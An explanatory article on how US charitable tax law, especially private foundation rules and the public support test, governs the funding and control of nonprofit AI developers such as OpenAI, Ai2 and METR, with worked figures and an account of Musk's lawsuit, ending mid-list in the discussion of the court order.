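# How charitable tax law shapes who can fund and control nonprofit AI developers

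## Public charities, private foundations and the AI developers they include

A nonprofit AI developer is a charity that builds or studies advanced artificial intelligence, or controls a company that does. The best known is the OpenAI Foundation, a Delaware charity that controls OpenAI Group, the company behind ChatGPT. Charities in the United States pay no federal income tax on most of their income, and their donors can usually deduct what they give. In return, federal tax law limits how a charity may use its money and deal with people close to it. For a research laboratory, these limits depend mostly on how many people fund it. A laboratory with one rich backer faces much tighter rules on what it may own and on its dealings with that backer than a laboratory with many donors does.

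### What a 501(c)(3) charity may and may not do

The exemption comes from section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. The permitted purposes include religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational work, testing for public safety, and preventing cruelty to children or animals. A Treasury regulation, the IRS's *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019), sets two tests. A charity's founding documents must limit it to these purposes and commit its assets to them even if it dissolves. It must also work mainly towards these purposes. Although the statute requires it to operate "exclusively" for them, a charity fails this second test only if more than an insubstantial part of its activity serves other purposes.

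A charity may make a profit and pay reasonable salaries for real work, but it may not distribute its profit to insiders the way a company pays dividends. Tax lawyers call such distributions inurement.

The rule against private benefit is wider, because it also covers outsiders. In one of the regulation's examples, a museum exhibits and sells work by promising local artists who have no connection to its trustees, and gives each artist 90 percent of the price. The museum does not qualify for exemption, because the benefit to the artists is more than incidental to its educational purpose. In another example, closer to a technology laboratory, a charity teaches a training programme under licence from a company that the charity's president owns. The company sets the tuition fees, supplies the trainers and takes over any new course materials when the licence ends. That charity does not qualify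 either, even if the royalties are reasonable, so a fair price is not a complete defence. A laboratory that existed only to run its founder's proprietary model would face much the same problem. A charity that controls a company with outside investors is a harder case, and the outcome depends heavily on who keeps control.

A charity also may not take part in election campaigns at all, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of what it does. An organisation cannot qualify as a charity if its main aim can be achieved only through legislation and it campaigns for that legislation. These limits hardly affect a laboratory, but they would be a real problem for a group whose whole purpose was to win a statutory ban on training more powerful models.

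### When building AI counts as scientific research

None of the listed purposes mentions computing, so an AI developer has to qualify under an existing one, usually "scientific". It can also qualify as "charitable", which the regulation defines to include the advancement of education or science. *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) quotes OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which commits the charity to the research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public's benefit. The certificate adds that the charity will "seek to open source technology for the public when applicable", which leaves it considerable discretion over what to release.

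The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 65-60* (1965), a published ruling on a body that ran seminars and contract research, requires a scientific organisation to further a scientific purpose through its research and to carry on that research in the public interest. The regulations do not define "scientific", so most of the detail concerns the public interest.

Applied research qualifies as readily as basic research. What falls outside is work that ordinarily accompanies commercial operations, such as routine product testing or the design of equipment. Research is in the public interest if it meets any one of three conditions:

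- the laboratory makes the results, including patents, copyrights, processes and formulae, available to the public on a nondiscriminatory basis;
- the laboratory does the research for the federal government, a state or a local government;
- the research aims to benefit the public, for example by training students, producing published findings, seeking a cure for a disease or attracting industry to a region.

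Research of the last kind still qualifies when a sponsor has the right to own the resulting patents. However, an organisation cannot have scientific status at all if it does research only for creators who are not themselves charities, or if it keeps ownership or control of more than an insubstantial portion of its patents, copyrights, processes or formulae without making them available to the public. An exclusive licence to one user is acceptable only if there is no other practicable way to put the invention to public use.

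These conditions apply to tax years from 1961 on, and an openly released model fits them much better than a closed one. The work described in the 2024 return of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle laboratory, closely matches the regulation. The return, as reproduced by the data site Siviq, describes "scientific research in the public interest" and lists 230 papers, more than 500 public code repositories and a language model, OLMo, released with its training data, code and weights (the learned numbers that make a model work).

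A laboratory that keeps its weights secret, perhaps because it thinks release would be dangerous, has more difficulty meeting the conditions. Weights closely resemble a process or a formula, and the laboratory is not offering them to everyone. It could sell access to the model to everyone on equal terms, but that is arguably not the same as making the process available. It could also publish most of its findings and argue that what it withholds is insubstantial. Its best option is probably to rely on another exempt purpose. The disqualification applies only to exemption as a scientific organisation, and the regulation exempts a body that in fact serves any listed purpose, whichever one it named in its application. The conditions on research therefore encourage a charity to be open but do not quite require it, which matters if safety sometimes calls for secrecy.

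### The default and the routes out of it

Charities that qualify under section 501(c)(3) are either private foundations or public charities. Section 509 of the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* defines a private foundation as any 501(c)(3) organisation outside four listed groups, and organisations in those groups are commonly called public charities. Under section 508 of the U.S. Code (2023), a charity "shall be presumed to be a private foundation" unless it notifies the Treasury that it is not one. According to the IRS's *Presumption of private foundation status*, charities give this notice on Form 1023, the application for exemption, but churches and very small charities do not have to.

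Congress created this default in 1969, after eight years of campaigning by Wright Patman, a Texas congressman. Patman went through foundations' tax returns and produced more than five thousand pages of reports on them (Rockefeller Archive Center, *From Populist Crusade to Comprehensive Regulation*). His pressure led the Treasury to do its own study of about 1,300 foundations, including every one with assets of $10 million or more (HistPhil 2020).

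The Treasury Department (1965) concluded that most foundations behaved properly but a minority did not, and it sorted the problems into six classes. Some donors bought from, sold to, rented from or borrowed from their own foundations. Some foundations held on to money that should have gone to charitable work. Some owned controlling stakes in businesses. Families took deductions for giving a foundation shares in companies they still controlled. A few foundations borrowed heavily, made questionable loans or speculated. Finally, donors and their relatives could dominate a board indefinitely, and the department observed that a donor often thinks of a foundation as "his" foundation.

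The Tax Reform Act, which President Nixon signed on 30 December 1969, turned much of this diagnosis into law. It strictly banned self-dealing, made payouts compulsory, limited shareholdings and taxed investment income. The Rockefeller Archive Center dates the split between foundations and public charities to that Act. That is right for the full system, but the Treasury's report mentions earlier differences. In 1964, for instance, Congress raised the ceiling on deductible gifts from 20 to 30 percent of a donor's income but kept it at 20 percent for gifts to private foundations.

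Tax law appears to base its rules on the source of a charity's money because broad support is a stand-in for outside scrutiny. In 1950, Treasury Secretary John Snyder defended a bill that, according to Caplin & Drysdale's *The 1969 Private Foundation Law*, targeted institutions that were "privately controlled" and had no financial support from the general public. A charity that has to keep persuading many donors has many people with a reason to watch it, while one that relies on a single fortune may have none. The proxy is crude, since small donors seldom read tax returns. The Treasury also saw advantages in single-donor funding, and its 1965 report praised foundations for their freedom to dissent from prevailing attitudes and to try untested ventures. An AI laboratory that put safety ahead of sales might need that freedom.

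The Treasury proposed that donors and their relatives hold no more than 25 percent of a foundation's board seats after its first 25 years, but Congress never adopted the limit. The 1969 rules therefore restrict what a donor may do with a private foundation but let the donor keep controlling it.

Section 509 excludes four groups of organisations from private foundation status. The first is universities, hospitals and similar institutions, which qualify because of the kind of institution they are, regardless of who funds them. The second is publicly supported charities, which qualify because of where their money comes from. They must meet one of two public support tests, one of which allows more income from fees for charitable work. The third is supporting organisations, which serve another public charity under its supervision or in close connection with it. Large donors and other disqualified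 persons must not control them. The fourth is organisations that exist exclusively to test for public safety.

Few bodies that evaluate AI models would take that last route, because gifts to organisations that use it are not deductible, as the Treasury Department noted in 1965. It might otherwise suit them, since the regulation's example is testing consumer products, such as electrical goods, to see whether they are safe for the public. A free-standing laboratory is not a university and usually has no parent charity to support, which leaves public support as the main route for AI developers.

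### Who can enforce the rules

A charity has no owners. Its directors vote on the board's decisions and owe their duties to the charity and its purposes. Members, if a charity has them, usually elect the directors; they resemble shareholders but have no claim on profits. If a Delaware charity's founding documents do not name any members, the law treats whoever elects the directors as the members, commonly the directors themselves. Donors give up ownership of what they give, and a gift alone does not give them a vote. "Insider" is an informal term for anyone placed to steer a charity's money towards themselves, such as directors, senior officers, founders, major donors and their families. The legal term is "disqualified person", which is defined differently for public charities and private foundations.

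The main tools of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) are penalty taxes on forbidden transactions and revocation of the tax exemption. Revocation is not automatic. The IRS regulation describes a museum that loses its exemption because its trustees, all art dealers, have it buy art from them at inflated prices. In a variant, the whole board resigns, and community members with no stake in the art trade replace it, stop the purchases and hire lawyers to recover the money. The museum then keeps its exemption, but the former trustees still owe the penalty taxes.

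The IRS, though, does little to hold a charity to its particular mission. Aprill and colleagues note that federal tax law generally does not require a charity to keep to the precise purpose in its certificate, so long as it pursues some valid exempt purpose. A charity can report a change of purpose on its annual return. OpenAI's 2021 return gave its mission as building AI that benefits humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but the mission statement in its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* omits that phrase. The wording on a return is not the legal purpose in a certificate, but the example shows how little federal tax law affects whether AI that "benefits humanity" must also be safe.

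Under state law, an attorney general can sue to keep charitable assets in charitable use and to make directors carry out their duties. Delaware courts have treated a charity's general assets as committed to that charity's own purposes. Delaware's attorney general is the main authority for OpenAI. California's attorney general may protect assets located in California, but only Delaware has authority over disputes about the make-up of OpenAI's board.

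Private parties can do much less. Delaware's statute lets members, but not directors as such, sue on a charity's behalf. In a January 2024 article, Aprill and colleagues thought it unclear whether anyone beyond current or former directors and the attorney general could bring a claim, unless a court took the rare step of authorising someone. Donors therefore have little say once they have given their money. Aprill and colleagues also called Delaware "remarkably hands-off" and doubted that regulators with depleted budgets could intervene effectively. That was too pessimistic in at least one respect, since both attorneys general later negotiated conditions for OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation.

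### The organisations

The quickest way to tell a public charity from a private foundation is by its annual return. Public charities file Form 990 (or a shorter version), and private foundations file Form 990-PF.

- The OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., filed as a public charity for 2024, with $14.7 million in assets and nine voting directors, eight of whom the OpenAI return counts as independent. That was before the reorganisation of October 2025, which left it with about a quarter of OpenAI Group, a stake that OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion.
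- The Allen Institute for AI had revenue of $206 million and assets of $139 million in 2024, and ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence* shows it switching from Form 990 to Form 990-PF for 2023. A ticked box on the 2024 return points to a private operating foundation, meaning one that spends mainly on its own programmes. An online directory entry, *The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a public charity with a ruling from August 2025, so its status may have changed again.
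- The Astera Institute, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb founded and leads, funds science and does its own AI research. It has filed as a private foundation every year since 2020 and held $2.62 billion at the end of 2024, according to ProPublica's *Astera Institute*. It reported a required payout of $125.8 million for that year, as Grantable's *Astera Institute* records, which suggests that it is not an operating foundation.
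- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a charity in Berkeley, California, that long worked on the theory of AI alignment and now mostly warns the public and policymakers about superintelligence.
- METR, also a Berkeley charity, measures what advanced models can do and reviews developers' claims about safety.
- The Mozilla Foundation is a California charity that owns the company behind the Firefox browser.
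- The Future of Life Institute is a charity that campaigns on the risks of AI and makes grants, and it matters here as a funder.
- LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025 to design safer AI systems, is a Canadian nonprofit.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. It has investors rather than donors, and section 501(c)(3) does not apply to it.

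## How the public support test counts a lab's donors

Most AI laboratories that want to be public charities therefore have to show that enough of their money comes from the public. They do this each year on Schedule A, an attachment to Form 990. Of the two public support tests, the one in section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) suits most research charities, because it deals mainly with gifts and grants. Its basic requirement is a single fraction:

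```
public support over five years
------------------------------   must be at least 1/3
total support over five years
```

The public support test covers the current tax year and the four before it. A charity that gets at least one third of its support from the public over those five years keeps its public charity status for the current year and the next.

### What goes into the fraction

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025), total support includes gifts and grants, interest, dividends, rents, royalties, the net profit of any business unrelated to the charity's purpose, and most other income. It also includes tax revenue that a government raises for the charity and the value of services or premises that the government provides free. It excludes gains on the sale of capital assets, such as shares, and fees that the charity earns from its charitable work.

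Public support leaves out investment and business income as well. It consists of the gifts, grants and government support, minus whatever any one private donor gave above 2 percent of total support. This limit is the 2 percent cap. Let T be total support, let G be the support from governments and publicly supported charities, and let g1, g2 and so on be the five-year totals from each private donor. Then:

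```
public support = G + min(g1, 0.02T) + min(g2, 0.02T) + ...
```

In the IRS's example, total support is $600,000, so the cap is $12,000. Six donors gave more than the cap. The largest, a foundation, gave $80,000, so the charity subtracts $68,000 from its public support. Together the six gave $199,000, of which $72,000 counts as public support and $127,000 does not. One of them, John Smith, never gave more than $5,000 in a year, but the cap applies to his five-year total, which is $16,000. The $127,000 still counts toward total support. A very large gift therefore usually lowers a charity's percentage, because nearly all of it is added to total support but not to public support.

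The cap is meant to keep an organization from qualifying as publicly supported on the gifts of a few rich people. In a 1966 ruling, the IRS said support had to come from "a wide segment of the public", not only from a few individuals or families. That ruling capped what counted from each donor at 1 percent of total support, which is stricter than today's rule.

Donors cannot avoid the cap by splitting a gift among relatives or companies. The charity must combine gifts from a donor, the donor's spouse, certain other family members, and entities in which they hold more than a threshold stake, and treat the total as one person's giving. Friends and colleagues ordinarily count separately, so a dozen early employees of the same technology company would count as a dozen members of the public, even if they all got rich from the same shares and hold similar views about AI.

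The cap does not apply to governments or to charities that count as publicly supported under section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi). It does apply to universities, churches and hospitals unless they would also pass that test. It also applies to private foundations, so a grant from a family's foundation counts the same way as a cheque from the family. Elsewhere in the instructions, the IRS groups foreign governments with American ones, so a grant from a British government institute would probably count in full.

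This exception can matter a great deal because a grant from another charity may be very large. Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI* lists a grant of $16,028,500 in 2017 from YC Org, a charity linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator. That was nearly half of the gifts OpenAI reported for the year. However, according to Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025), a public charity's grant is exempt from the cap only to the extent that no donor earmarked the money for the recipient. Without this limit, a donor could send $10 million through a friendly charity and have all of it count as public support.

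The public support test excludes capital gains, which helps charities that own shares or cryptocurrency. If a founder gives a laboratory tokens worth $10 million and the laboratory later sells them for $100 million, the test counts the $10 million gift but not the $90 million gain. Interest and dividends count only in the denominator, total support, so they lower the publicly supported share. This can hurt a charity that is living on its savings. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025) shows spending of about $6.5 million in 2024 and revenue of about $1.5 million. When revenue is that low, interest on the reserves can become a noticeable part of total support. Because the test covers five years, one year of low revenue has little effect if the other four were better.

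A charity that uses accrual accounting records the full present value of a grant payable over several years when it receives the commitment. The whole grant then drops out of the test's window five years later, even if the money arrived gradually.

### How few donors are enough

Suppose all of a laboratory's support comes from private donors who have each reached the cap. Each donor adds exactly 2 percentage points to public support, however much they gave. The laboratory needs 17 donors, who make 34 percent, to pass the one-third test, because 16 make only 32 percent. It needs only five to reach 10 percent, the threshold for a fallback test. Under the 1 percent cap of 1966, it would have needed 34 donors to reach one third.

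The seventeen donors do not have to give similar amounts. One could provide 68 percent of the money and the other sixteen 2 percent each, and the laboratory would still have 34 percent public support. If thousands of small donors replaced the sixteen, the large donor could provide only slightly more, up to about 68.7 percent. The remaining 31.3 percent would count in full, and the 2 percent counted from the large donor would bring the total to one-third.

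A charity can comfortably pass the public support test while one person supplies two thirds of its budget. If that person stopped giving, the laboratory would probably have to close or shrink drastically, and everyone on its staff and board would know it. The test excludes a laboratory funded entirely by one donor, but passing it is weak evidence that a laboratory is independent of its largest donor.

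The test is hard for AI developers because they need large gifts from donors other than their main funders. METR had revenue of $13.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Five years at that level would bring in about $68 million, and the cap would be about $1.36 million per donor. A laboratory with METR's budget and no small donors would need seventeen people or foundations each giving about $273,000 a year. That is demanding but possible, because enough wealthy people are worried about AI.

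The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is much bigger, with contributions of $53 million in 2021, $103 million in 2022, $110 million in 2023 and $204 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's summaries of its returns. Two percent of the $470 million total is $9.4 million. To reach one third, Ai2 would need about $157 million in countable support over those four years alone, from governments, publicly supported charities or private donors giving up to $9.4 million each. Charity Navigator lists Ai2 as a publicly supported charity with an IRS ruling from 2020, but Ai2 switched to private foundation returns and so had no public support percentage to report for 2023 or 2024. The Astera Institute, also a private foundation, has none either, so two of the best-funded American charities doing AI research reported no public support percentage on their latest returns.

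### OpenAI's return for 2016 to 2020

OpenAI passed the public support test when it still relied on donations. Its 2020 return contains the full calculation for its first five calendar years.

| Item | Amount, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|
| Gifts and grants | $133,172,450 |
| Interest, rents and similar income | $96,787 |
| Other income | $70,522 |
| Total support | $133,339,759 |
| 2 percent cap, per donor | $2,666,795 |
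| Giving above the cap | $41,040,826 |
| Public support | $92,131,624 |

Dividing public support by total support gives 69.1 percent, up from 68.39 percent the previous year and more than twice what OpenAI needed. Gifts rose from $13.8 million in 2016 to $49.9 million in 2018, then fell to $2.7 million in 2020, after OpenAI had set up a company that could take investment. The calculation uses only five-year totals, so the drop in 2020 did little to lower the percentage.

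OpenAI did not have the broad base of donors that a result of 69.1 percent suggests. Elon Musk, who co-founded the charity and co-chaired its board until 2018, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, according to the 2026 court order in FindLaw's *Musk v. Altman*. That is more than a quarter of all the gifts on the return. Musk gave first through a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives money for a project, and later through donor-advised funds, accounts at public charities that let donors advise where the money goes. Gifts made in these ways may not be subject to the cap.

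The public version of the return withholds donors' names, so it does not show how OpenAI treated Musk's money. If OpenAI counted all $38 million as public support, treating Musk as one private donor instead would have limited the countable amount to $2.67 million. Public support would have fallen by $35.3 million to about $56.8 million, or 42.6 percent of total support. OpenAI would still have passed, but by a much smaller margin.

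The grantmaker Open Philanthropy was another very large donor. Its *OpenAI General Support* (2017) records that it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years in March 2017. If the cap had applied to both Musk and Open Philanthropy, OpenAI would have had to exclude about $62.7 million for those two donors. It excluded only $41.0 million for all its donors. At least $21.6 million from one or both of the two must therefore have escaped the cap, assuming that the money reached OpenAI in these years and that OpenAI reported it as gifts on its return. Musk's total includes $12.7 million for office space, which OpenAI may have recorded differently. Even without that amount, the two exclusions would total about $50 million, so some of the money must still have escaped the cap.

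This makes the 42.6 percent less certain than it looks. It is correct if the cap was already applied to Open Philanthropy's grant. But OpenAI may have counted both sources in full, with the $41.0 million coming from other large donors. In that case, capping both would leave public support of about $29.5 million, or 22.1 percent, and OpenAI would have missed one third and needed the fallback test. Whether OpenAI passed comfortably thus depended heavily on the legal route its largest gifts took. Outsiders cannot reconstruct the result because a charity keeps its list of donors above the cap in its own records. The IRS tells charities not to file the list because it might become public.

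### Falling short of one third

A charity with less than one third can still qualify if its public support is at least 10 percent and the "facts and circumstances" show that it is publicly supported. The IRS's *Publicly Supported*, a web page last revised in 2009, adds that the charity must be set up and run so as to attract new public or government support on a continuous basis. It must also satisfy some or all of five factors:

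- the percentage of its support that comes from the public;
- the sources of that support;
- whether its governing body is representative;
- whether the public can use its facilities or services;
- for membership organisations, whether the membership is open and broad.

According to an IRS training text, these facts are generally meant to show that the charity will attract the kind of support the law intends. A charity that relies on this test must explain on Schedule A why it qualifies, starting with whether it runs a continuous and genuine fundraising programme.

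A laboratory that releases its models openly has a good argument that it provides public services, since anyone can download the models. One that keeps its models secret would need other evidence, such as published research or free training. The IRS also considers whether the board represents the broad interests of the public. Many laboratories would have more trouble showing this, because a board of founders, funders and technical experts may not represent those interests. OpenAI's 2020 return counted four of its eight voting directors as independent, but a director can be independent of management without representing anyone outside the field.

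The fallback would be a realistic option for a laboratory with a few large backers, because five private donors who each reach the 2 percent cap are enough to meet its 10 percent minimum. Its weakness is that it depends on judgement. A charity with 12 percent public support has to persuade the IRS that it qualifies if the IRS ever asks, whereas one with 34 percent qualifies on its percentage alone.

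A charity can also leave an "unusual grant" out of both the numerator and the denominator. The grant must come from a disinterested person who was attracted by the charity's publicly supported nature. It must also be unusual and unexpected because of its size, and large enough to endanger the charity's publicly supported status. The IRS's example is a gift of undeveloped land worth $600,000. The charity may exclude the grant even if the money arrives over several years. It lists the amount of each such grant on its return, but not the donor's name.

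This exclusion is a poor fit for AI laboratories' usual patrons, though it would suit a surprise bequest or a stranger's sudden gift of cryptocurrency. Musk was a co-founder and director who gave $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, so his gifts were hardly unexpected or disinterested. Open Philanthropy's grant began a partnership with OpenAI, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, among OpenAI's directors from 2017. OpenAI does not seem to have claimed the exclusion. The gifts on its Schedule A match the contributions on its annual returns to the dollar in every year from 2016 to 2020, so no grant was left out.

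The most generous concession is for new charities. If the IRS has accepted a charity as publicly supported from the start, the charity keeps that status for its first five tax years whatever its percentage. It ticks a box on Schedule A and skips the rest of the calculation, although the IRS advises it to track its public support anyway. In the sixth year it has to pass the test, but if its sixth-year percentage is too low, it can rely on the result for its first five years.

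Five years may be a reasonable time for a museum to build up a list of donors, but the field of AI can change greatly in that time. OpenAI incorporated in December 2015, and its tax return for 2020 lists GPT-3, then a model of unprecedented size, among the year's achievements. A laboratory with one backer could hire its first employee and build a frontier model before the source of its money affected its tax status.

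### Compute, contracts and sales

Besides grants, an AI laboratory may rely on computing power donated by a company or on selling access to its models. The second public support test, in section 509(a)(2), may work better for charities that earn fees. A charity that fails one test may qualify under the other. The second test requires more than one third of a charity's support to come from gifts, membership fees and receipts from activities related to its purpose. At most one third may come from investment income and the after-tax profits of unrelated businesses that it acquired since mid-1975. The five-year window and the grace period for new charities are the same as in the first test, but there is no 10 percent fallback.

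| Source of money | Section 170(b)(1)(A)(vi) test | Section 509(a)(2) test |
|---|---|---|
| Gift from a private donor | Counts up to 2 percent of five-year total support | Counts in full, or not at all if the donor is a disqualified person |
| Government grant | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| Computing that a company donates | Outside the calculation | Outside the calculation |
| Fees for work related to the charity's purpose | Outside the fraction, but cannot be almost all of the charity's support | Count up to $5,000 or 1 percent of the year's support per customer, whichever is greater |
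| Interest and dividends | In total support only | In total support only, and subject to the one-third ceiling |
| Capital gains | Outside the calculation | Outside the calculation |

The first test is clearly better for a laboratory funded by a modest number of large grants. The second test excludes gifts from disqualified persons, who include major donors. A laboratory with seventeen equal donors would have 34 percent public support under the first test, but probably none under the second, because each donor would probably be large enough to be disqualified. The second test is more favorable for medium-sized gifts, which count in full.

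Neither test counts donated services or the free use of a company's equipment, so donated computing is left out. A laboratory that receives $10 million in cash from thousands of small donors and $100 million worth of cloud computing from one technology company therefore has public support of 100 percent. If the company instead gave $100 million in cash for the laboratory to buy the same computing, total support would be $110 million, and the cap would limit the countable part of the company's gift to $2.2 million. Public support would then be $12.2 million, or 11.1 percent. The laboratory depends on the company just as much when the computing is donated, and perhaps more, because it cannot take donated cloud time to a competitor.

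This gap is serious because the test is supposed to detect reliance on a few private interests, and computing takes up so much of an AI developer's budget. The form of the gift also matters. Chips that a company gives outright are property, so they count as a gift at a reasonable valuation, subject to the cap. Free time on a government's supercomputer counts in full, unless the government generally offers it to the public for free.

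OpenAI received corporate help of this kind in 2016, when Microsoft supplied computing at a discount in return for being named as a sponsor, according to the court order in Musk's lawsuit. Cash from a sponsor that gets little more than an acknowledgement counts as a gift, but a discount on computing looks more like a donated service, which would not count. This distinction is easy to miss. OpenAI's 2020 return lists donated "Computing Services" worth $51,337 as a noncash contribution, and its Schedule A uses the same total for contributions as the main return, so OpenAI apparently included the services. The amount was far too small to affect the result.

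A government payment is a grant if its main purpose is to benefit the public directly, and a fee if it mainly serves the immediate needs of the agency that pays. In an IRS example, a state agency's payment to an institute to train the agency's own employees is a fee. By the same reasoning, a government grant to develop and publish safety tests for everyone should count in full. A contract to test a model that an agency is about to buy would be a fee, and the second test would count it only up to the limit for each customer. The stated purpose of a contract could therefore affect the tax status of an organisation that evaluates AI models.

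The second test suits a laboratory that sells access to its models to many customers. If a laboratory earns $90 million from individual subscribers and receives $10 million from its founder, the first test excludes the subscriptions and measures only the gifts. Because all the gifts come from one person, public support is 2 percent. The second test excludes the founder's money from public support but counts the subscriptions in full, so the result is 90 percent. A laboratory with a popular product could therefore be a public charity even if its founder gave every donated dollar.

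Sales to large companies help less. If a laboratory's support is $100 million a year, at most $1 million from each business customer counts as public support. A laboratory with no other support would need 34 customers paying at least $1 million each to exceed one third. A laboratory whose only support came from a single licence to a cloud company would have 1 percent public support.

All this assumes that selling access furthers a charitable purpose, which a laboratory would have to show. Giving researchers cheap access to a model for safety work probably does. Ordinary commercial sales at market prices may not, and if the IRS treated them as an unrelated business, the profit would count towards total support but not public support under either test. Under the second test, it would also count towards the one-third limit on investment and business income. Moving the sales into a subsidiary,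 as OpenAI did, does not help, because the charity then receives dividends instead of fees.

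## Giving through donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsors

A large donor can raise a laboratory's public support percentage by giving through another charity instead of directly, using either a donor-advised fund or, while the laboratory lacks its own tax exemption, a fiscal sponsor. Elon Musk gave to OpenAI both ways, and his later lawsuit tested whether a donor who does so keeps any legal rights over the gift.

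### How one donor's money becomes public support

A gift through a donor-advised fund works as follows:

1. The donor transfers cash or shares to the charity that runs the fund and takes a tax deduction for that year. The charity now owns the assets, and the donor cannot get them back.
2. The donor advises the charity to make a grant to a laboratory. The charity has no legal duty to follow this advice.
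3. The charity makes the grant in its own name.
4. The laboratory reports the grant on Schedule A as support from a publicly supported charity, so the 2 percent cap does not apply.

Suppose a laboratory receives $60 million over five years, $10 million of it from small donors and $50 million from one founder. If the founder gives directly, only $1.2 million of the $50 million counts as public support under the 2 percent cap. Public support is then $11.2 million, or 18.7 percent, and the laboratory has to rely on the facts and circumstances test. If the founder gives through a donor-advised fund, the whole $60 million counts and public support is 100 percent, though the laboratory depends on the founder just as much. A private foundation can also avoid the cap by making its grants through a donor-advised fund.

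Earmarked money stays under the cap, but this rule is the weak point. Charities generally don't treat a donor's advice as earmarking, because the charity that owns the money is free to reject the advice.

That argument is harder to make for a fiscal sponsor, whose donors usually give to fund a particular project. In a court filing in Musk's case, OpenAI (2025) cited a 1968 IRS ruling under which the sponsor must keep control and discretion over the money. It also quoted a fiscal sponsorship handbook's warning against any agreement that lets the donor decide which project receives the funds. While the project has no tax exemption, the gift counts in the sponsor's public support test, subject to the sponsor's cap. Once the project becomes a separate charity, the sponsor can pass the money on as a grant, which counts in full in the project's own test unless a donor earmarked it.

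In December 2017, the IRS and the Treasury proposed in Notice 2017-73 to close part of this gap. For the public support test only, a laboratory would treat a grant from a donor-advised fund as a gift from the fund's donor. In the example above, public support would fall back to 18.7 percent. If the fund's sponsor did not name the donor, the laboratory would have to treat that grant and all its other anonymous gifts as coming from one person. Grants the sponsor made from its own money, without a donor's advice, would still count in full.

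The look-through would make the test a much better measure of dependence on one donor, but the rule on anonymous gifts is crude. A laboratory could count no more support from forty unrelated anonymous donors than from one. The proposal also would not cover fiscal sponsors, which would still be subject only to the earmarking rule.

Applying the public-support cap to grants from donor-advised funds still appears to be only a proposal. The Treasury's draft regulations of November 2023 mainly defined the funds and set out which grants would incur penalty taxes, leaving public support for later. The IRS's instructions for 2025 returns, which charities file in 2026, still exempt grants from publicly supported charities from the cap.

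### What the donor can deduct

Donors also have their own tax reasons to choose a public charity over a private foundation. A donor-advised fund gets public charity treatment because a public charity owns it. A private operating foundation gets the same treatment. The deduction limits below are percentages of the donor's adjusted gross income for the year, and the donor can carry any excess forward for five years.

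| Gift | Public charity, donor-advised fund or private operating foundation | Other private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Full amount, up to 60 percent of income | Full amount, up to 30 percent |
| Listed shares held for more than a year | Market value, up to 30 percent | Market value, up to 20 percent |
| Unlisted shares held for more than a year | Market value, up to 30 percent | Usually only what the donor paid, up to 20 percent |

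The last row matters most for people who work at AI companies, because their shares may have cost them very little and may be worth a great deal before the company lists. Donors to a private foundation can deduct market value only for shares with readily available market quotations. Shares that the holder is not yet allowed to sell might therefore fail to qualify even after a listing. The donor and the donor's family also cannot deduct market value for gifts to private foundations that add up to more than 10 percent of the company's stock.

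An employee with an income of $5 million might give away unlisted shares that cost $100,000 and are now worth $1 million. Since 2026, donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5 percent of their income, which is $25,000 here. Each dollar deducted saves a top-rate taxpayer 35 cents of federal tax.

| | Public charity or donor-advised fund | Private foundation that is not an operating foundation |
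|---|---|---|
| Value used for the deduction | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Deduction after the 0.5 percent floor | $975,000 | $75,000 |
| Income tax saved | $341,250 | $26,250 |
| Capital gains tax avoided, at 23.8 percent | $214,200 | $214,200 |
| Total federal tax benefit | $555,450 | $240,450 |

The employee is $315,000 better off giving to the public charity or the donor-advised fund. If the shares were listed and freely saleable, the two columns would be the same, because $1 million is exactly 20 percent of the employee's income.

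The deduction matters much less to a founder who gives away nearly everything. Suppose a founder whose shares cost almost nothing gives 80 percent of them to a public charity, sells the other 20 percent, and has little other income. The 30 percent limit allows a deduction of only about 6 percent of the original holding. With a private foundation and listed shares, it would be 4 percent. The rest of the deduction expires unused unless the founder has large income in the next five years. The tax preference for public charities is therefore strongest for employees who give a modest part of their shares before a listing. A founder giving away a fortune has less tax reason to avoid a private foundation and may choose one for the control it offers.

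### Musk's lawsuit

According to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Musk first gave through YC.org, on OpenAI's instructions, while OpenAI was waiting for its tax exemption. Before he gave, YC.org assured him that it could pass the money on. He then gave through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, under terms stating that donors no longer controlled what they had contributed.

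Musk sued in August 2024, claiming among other things that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning a duty to use his gifts for the specific purpose he gave them for. He said he gave on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit.

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the court to decide the case without a trial. It argued that Musk had no right to sue because, legally, he had not given OpenAI any of the cash. Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org had owned the money when they granted it, it said, so only they could be the donors, and Musk had received tax benefits because he had given up control. OpenAI relied heavily on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, a 2022 decision in which a federal appeals court held that a donor could not sue the charity running his donor-advised fund over its fees. OpenAI added that its tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted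 gifts, and that Musk had access to them and never objected. It also argued that even a direct gift would have been for general purposes and would not have created a trust that Musk could enforce.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the request on 15 January 2026. Her reasoning on the intermediaries, set out in the order on FindLaw, began by separating Musk's case from *Pinkert*:

- Pinkert had sued the charity holding his fund over its fees, while Musk was suing the final recipient for breaking the terms of a gift.
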